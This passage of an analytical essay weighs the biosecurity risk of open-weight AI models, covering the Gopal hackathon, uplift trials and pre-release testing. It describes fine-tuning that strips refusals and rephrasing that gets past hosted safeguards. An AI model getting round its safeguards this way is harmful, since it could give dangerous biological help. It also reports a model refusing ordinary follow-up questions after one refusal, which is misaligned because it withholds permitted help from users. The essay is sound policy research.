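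Moonshot also appears to have filtered only the later stages of training. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the model kept whatever it had learnt about attacks before then. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning, so their results can't be used to predict how well Moonshot's filtering would survive fine-tuning. Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, before anyone else had trained it on the missing material.

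### How far "no matter how robustly safeguarded" holds

Gopal's claim that fine-tuning undoes safeguards is as well supported for refusal training as an experimental claim can be. Researchers have tried many ways of making refusals permanent, and people with access to the weights have defeated every one that independent testers have examined closely. Unlearning has proved little more durable.

The phrase is too strong for data filtering. The filtered language models withstood the largest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, and failed only when the attacker also gave them the answer. The protein models failed, but their attackers had exactly the right data, ready to use. In both cases, the safeguard's strength depended on whether the attacker could obtain what the developer had left out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly judges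 that, for biological models, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them when the data is public.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting the proteins of a particular family of viruses only with data from that family. They suggest that access to the most sensitive data be restricted, as well as access to the models. Gopal and colleagues did not consider this option for developers and governments in 2023. A filter might then last, because an attacker would have nothing to train on. It would do much less to prevent the help that worried Gopal and colleagues most, a clear explanation of papers that anyone can already read.

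## Whether the safeguards were holding back dangerous help

Removing a model's refusals matters only if they withheld something an attacker could use. Gopal and colleagues looked for evidence of this at an MIT hackathon, where 17 people spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus.

### The hackathon

Gopal's team chose this virus because it killed 50 to 100 million people but would probably not cause a severe pandemic now. Its descendants still circulate, so most people have some immunity. After talking to virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists, the team estimated a chance of about 95% that a released virus would fail to spread. They recruited participants around Boston through professional networks. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology but not virology.

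Each participant put requests to the Base and Spicy models side by side and could use either model's answer to frame the next question. They could also search the web for papers the models mentioned. Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to make every request openly malicious. The Base model almost always refused these requests, and after one refusal it often refused later questions that were not openly malicious. The Spicy model nearly always tried to answer, though it often raised ethical or legal concerns first.

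To score the results, Esvelt mapped several routes to the virus and listed the key information each required. His co-authors then compared the participants' chat logs with this checklist. They kept the checklist private because publishing it would have revealed the routes. As a result, outsiders cannot check the scoring.

No participant gathered enough information to complete any route, although one came very close. Where participants had missed an item, the authors questioned the Spicy model themselves and found each time that it could supply the information if asked the right question. They reported that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

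Novices are the least able to meet that condition. The participants lost a good deal of time to invented citations and false facts. The authors' own questioning shows what the model contained, but the participants' logs are better evidence of what a non-specialist could get out of it. The participants fell short. All but one found the Spicy model much more helpful than the Base model, which is unsurprising because the Base model refused almost everything.

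### The missing comparison

The hackathon had no group that used only web search, so it could not measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond web search, books and other existing sources. If people with only a search engine would have found nearly as many items on the checklist, the Base model's refusals held back very little.

1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* sets two tests for any claim that open-weight models make biological weapons more likely. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and a lack of that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little. The hackathon tested neither point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Stuart Buck, a specialist in research policy, also objected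 that it had no control group. Buck added that the participants never had to do anything in the real world, so the study could not show whether they could have followed the instructions.

Jeff Kaufman (2023), who worked with some of the paper's authors at SecureBio, was a friendlier critic. In *Public Weights?*, he wrote that the paper showed "pretty well" that people can easily remove the safeguards from a public model. But he thought it left open whether models were already bringing people closer to causing a pandemic, and he wanted a follow-up with a control group that had no language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market gave that outcome only a 17% chance.

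A co-author posting as "a_g" replied to 1a3orn and conceded much of this. The team had discussed including a search-only group before the hackathon and decided against it. a_g agreed that without one, the paper did not show that the open-weight models of the day significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But a_g stood by the claim about future models because, as the paper argued, a language model can act as an expert tutor. a_g suggested that anyone who doubted this should be willing to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years.

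The authors posted a revised version on 1 November 2023 that added the word "future" to the title and narrowed the central claim. The first version had concluded that releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" would spread the knowledge needed to acquire biological weapons. The revision limited that conclusion to future, more capable models.

This brought the claim closer to what the authors believed, but the hackathon then gave it less support. 1a3orn pointed out that an experiment on a 2023 model is nearly irrelevant if the conclusion depends on what later models will be like. The co-author accepted that the criticism was reasonable, and said the team had wanted a demonstration because policymakers might not otherwise see how a model could help a non-expert.

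1a3orn's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that most of the questions a laboratory tutor gets are innocent, such as how to check whether an experiment has worked. Even a hosted model with excellent safeguards will answer these, because it has to if it is to be useful to biologists. If the danger comes mainly from this sort of tutoring, keeping the weights private will not prevent it. Open weights add to the risk only where a hosted model would have refused and the person could not have got round the refusal by rephrasing the question.

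### Controlled studies since 2023

Studies with search-only groups appeared within months. In a letter to the US standards agency, *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) cited two of them, one by the research institute RAND and the other by OpenAI. They wrote that, on that evidence, current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk", but added that the models were advancing rapidly.

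Later trials used much stronger models and got mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a small study with 57 participants, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading language models, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without language models on three of the four tests with expert scores.

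In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks without being taught how to do them. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

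This is the best evidence so far against premise 3 as it applies to novices, but it is weaker than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real difference. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

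The two trials are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues tested whether they could make an experiment work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. 1a3orn's second test is whether a shortage of written advice is the main obstacle, and for novices in mid-2025 it does not seem to have been.

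That may be less true of people who already have laboratory skills. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. One of the experts, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, noted that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has been stopping people.

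Neither trial supports a claim specifically about open-weight models. Hong and colleagues used only hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models that Zhang and colleagues name are also hosted, and their participants used them with safeguards in place. Even so, 89.6% of those participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses. This supports 1a3orn's point about rephrasing, at least for 2025, because attackers have little reason to look for a model without safeguards if the safeguards barely hinder them.

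Some hosted models are now much stricter. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on dangerous biology questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of the questions, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. As the best safeguards improve, an attacker has more to gain from using a model that has none.

### What the models can do now

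Models have also become much better at biology since these trials. In spring 2025, Transformer reports, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting that SecureBio designed to be hard to answer from textbooks. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off, and the models exceeded every human expert score on its question-and-answer tests. Their results were also strong, though less conclusive, on tests that required carrying out a task.

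These are hosted models too, but open-weight models are not far behind. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the refusal test, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger if developers of open-weight models filter their training data. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of the hosted models in Hong's trial.

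The forecast that models would become more knowledgeable and more reliable has therefore come true. Whether this amounts to serious help towards a weapon is still uncertain, because test scores are a poor guide to practical success in the laboratory. SecureBio similarly argues in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that a model can directly exploit a software flaw it finds, whereas someone with a biological plan still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the work. SecureBio expects the danger to grow gradually, with no single clear threshold. Hong's result shows a wide gap between test scores and practical success in mid-2025, but that gap may have narrowed since.

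### Testing a model before publishing its weights

If the danger depends on the model, a developer needs to know what a particular model could do without its safeguards. In the letter to NIST, Esvelt and colleagues recommended testing every model twice before deployment, once with its safeguards in place and once after fine-tuning it to remove them. They suggested that standards might bar the developer from publishing the weights if the model crossed a danger threshold only in the second test.

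This rule is more usable than the 2023 paper's general conclusion, because it allows the release of any model that stays below the threshold even without safeguards. It also does not rely on refusal rates. For example, Reflection AI reports in the abstract of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That rate describes the model as downloaded and is little guide to what it could do after an evening's fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise recommends that pre-release tests include performance after hostile fine-tuning.

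OpenAI ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing while preserving its general ability. They then gave it the extra training in biology and compared it with three open-weight models from Chinese companies and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

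On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It also did much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four more tests run with SecureBio, it scored about as well as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model would give novices meaningful help they could not otherwise get, enabling them to create a known biological threat. The company had already placed o3 below this level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach it either. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged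 that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk, and released it.

The test assumed all of premise 1 and measured whether premise 3 was true. It was fairly demanding, since the researchers put far more effort into the model than a casual attacker would. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

Using existing open-weight models as a baseline is more worrying. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, open-weight models could pass any threshold through a series of small steps, with no single release looking important. The fixed "High" threshold guards against this, but OpenAI set it and judged its own model against it. The test was also limited to the methods of 2025, and later attackers may have better ones.

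*ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of models on practical biology tasks, suggests that developers could restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. Under this approach, no user would get help with evading the screening of DNA orders, and some other sensitive abilities would be available only at certain levels of access. A developer that publishes weights can't check who is asking, as a company that hosts its model can, so it would have to leave such an ability out for everyone, including legitimate researchers, and hope that nobody trained it back in.

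### Insurance or a ban

Gopal and colleagues wanted insurers to make this judgement, under a scheme of catastrophe liability and compulsory insurance. 1a3orn objected that this would in effect be a ban, and argued that people would never have released 99.9% of open-source software if the government had required such insurance for it in 1995. One of Gopal's co-authors argued elsewhere that insurance would be far cheaper for a model that robust tests had shown to be safe.

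The comparison with 1995 is not quite fair. The proposal covers only foreseeable catastrophes, and hardly any software then could plausibly have caused one, so most of it would have cost nothing to insure. But 1a3orn's worry is reasonable for a capable language model, because no test can show that it couldn't contribute to one. Suppose an insurer put the yearly chance that a released model would contribute to a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would be $10 million a year, before the insurer added its own costs and a margin for uncertainty. A large company could pay that, but a university group giving its model away could not. If lawmakers capped liability at $10 billion, as the proposal allows, the expected loss would fall to $100,000 a year.

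The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and an insurer's estimate would not be much better. There are few past attacks to learn from, and the results of the largest laboratory trial were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling of success. An insurer whose estimate could be off by a factor of ten would probably charge for the worse case. The developer would also find it hard to end its exposure, since it could not recall the model.
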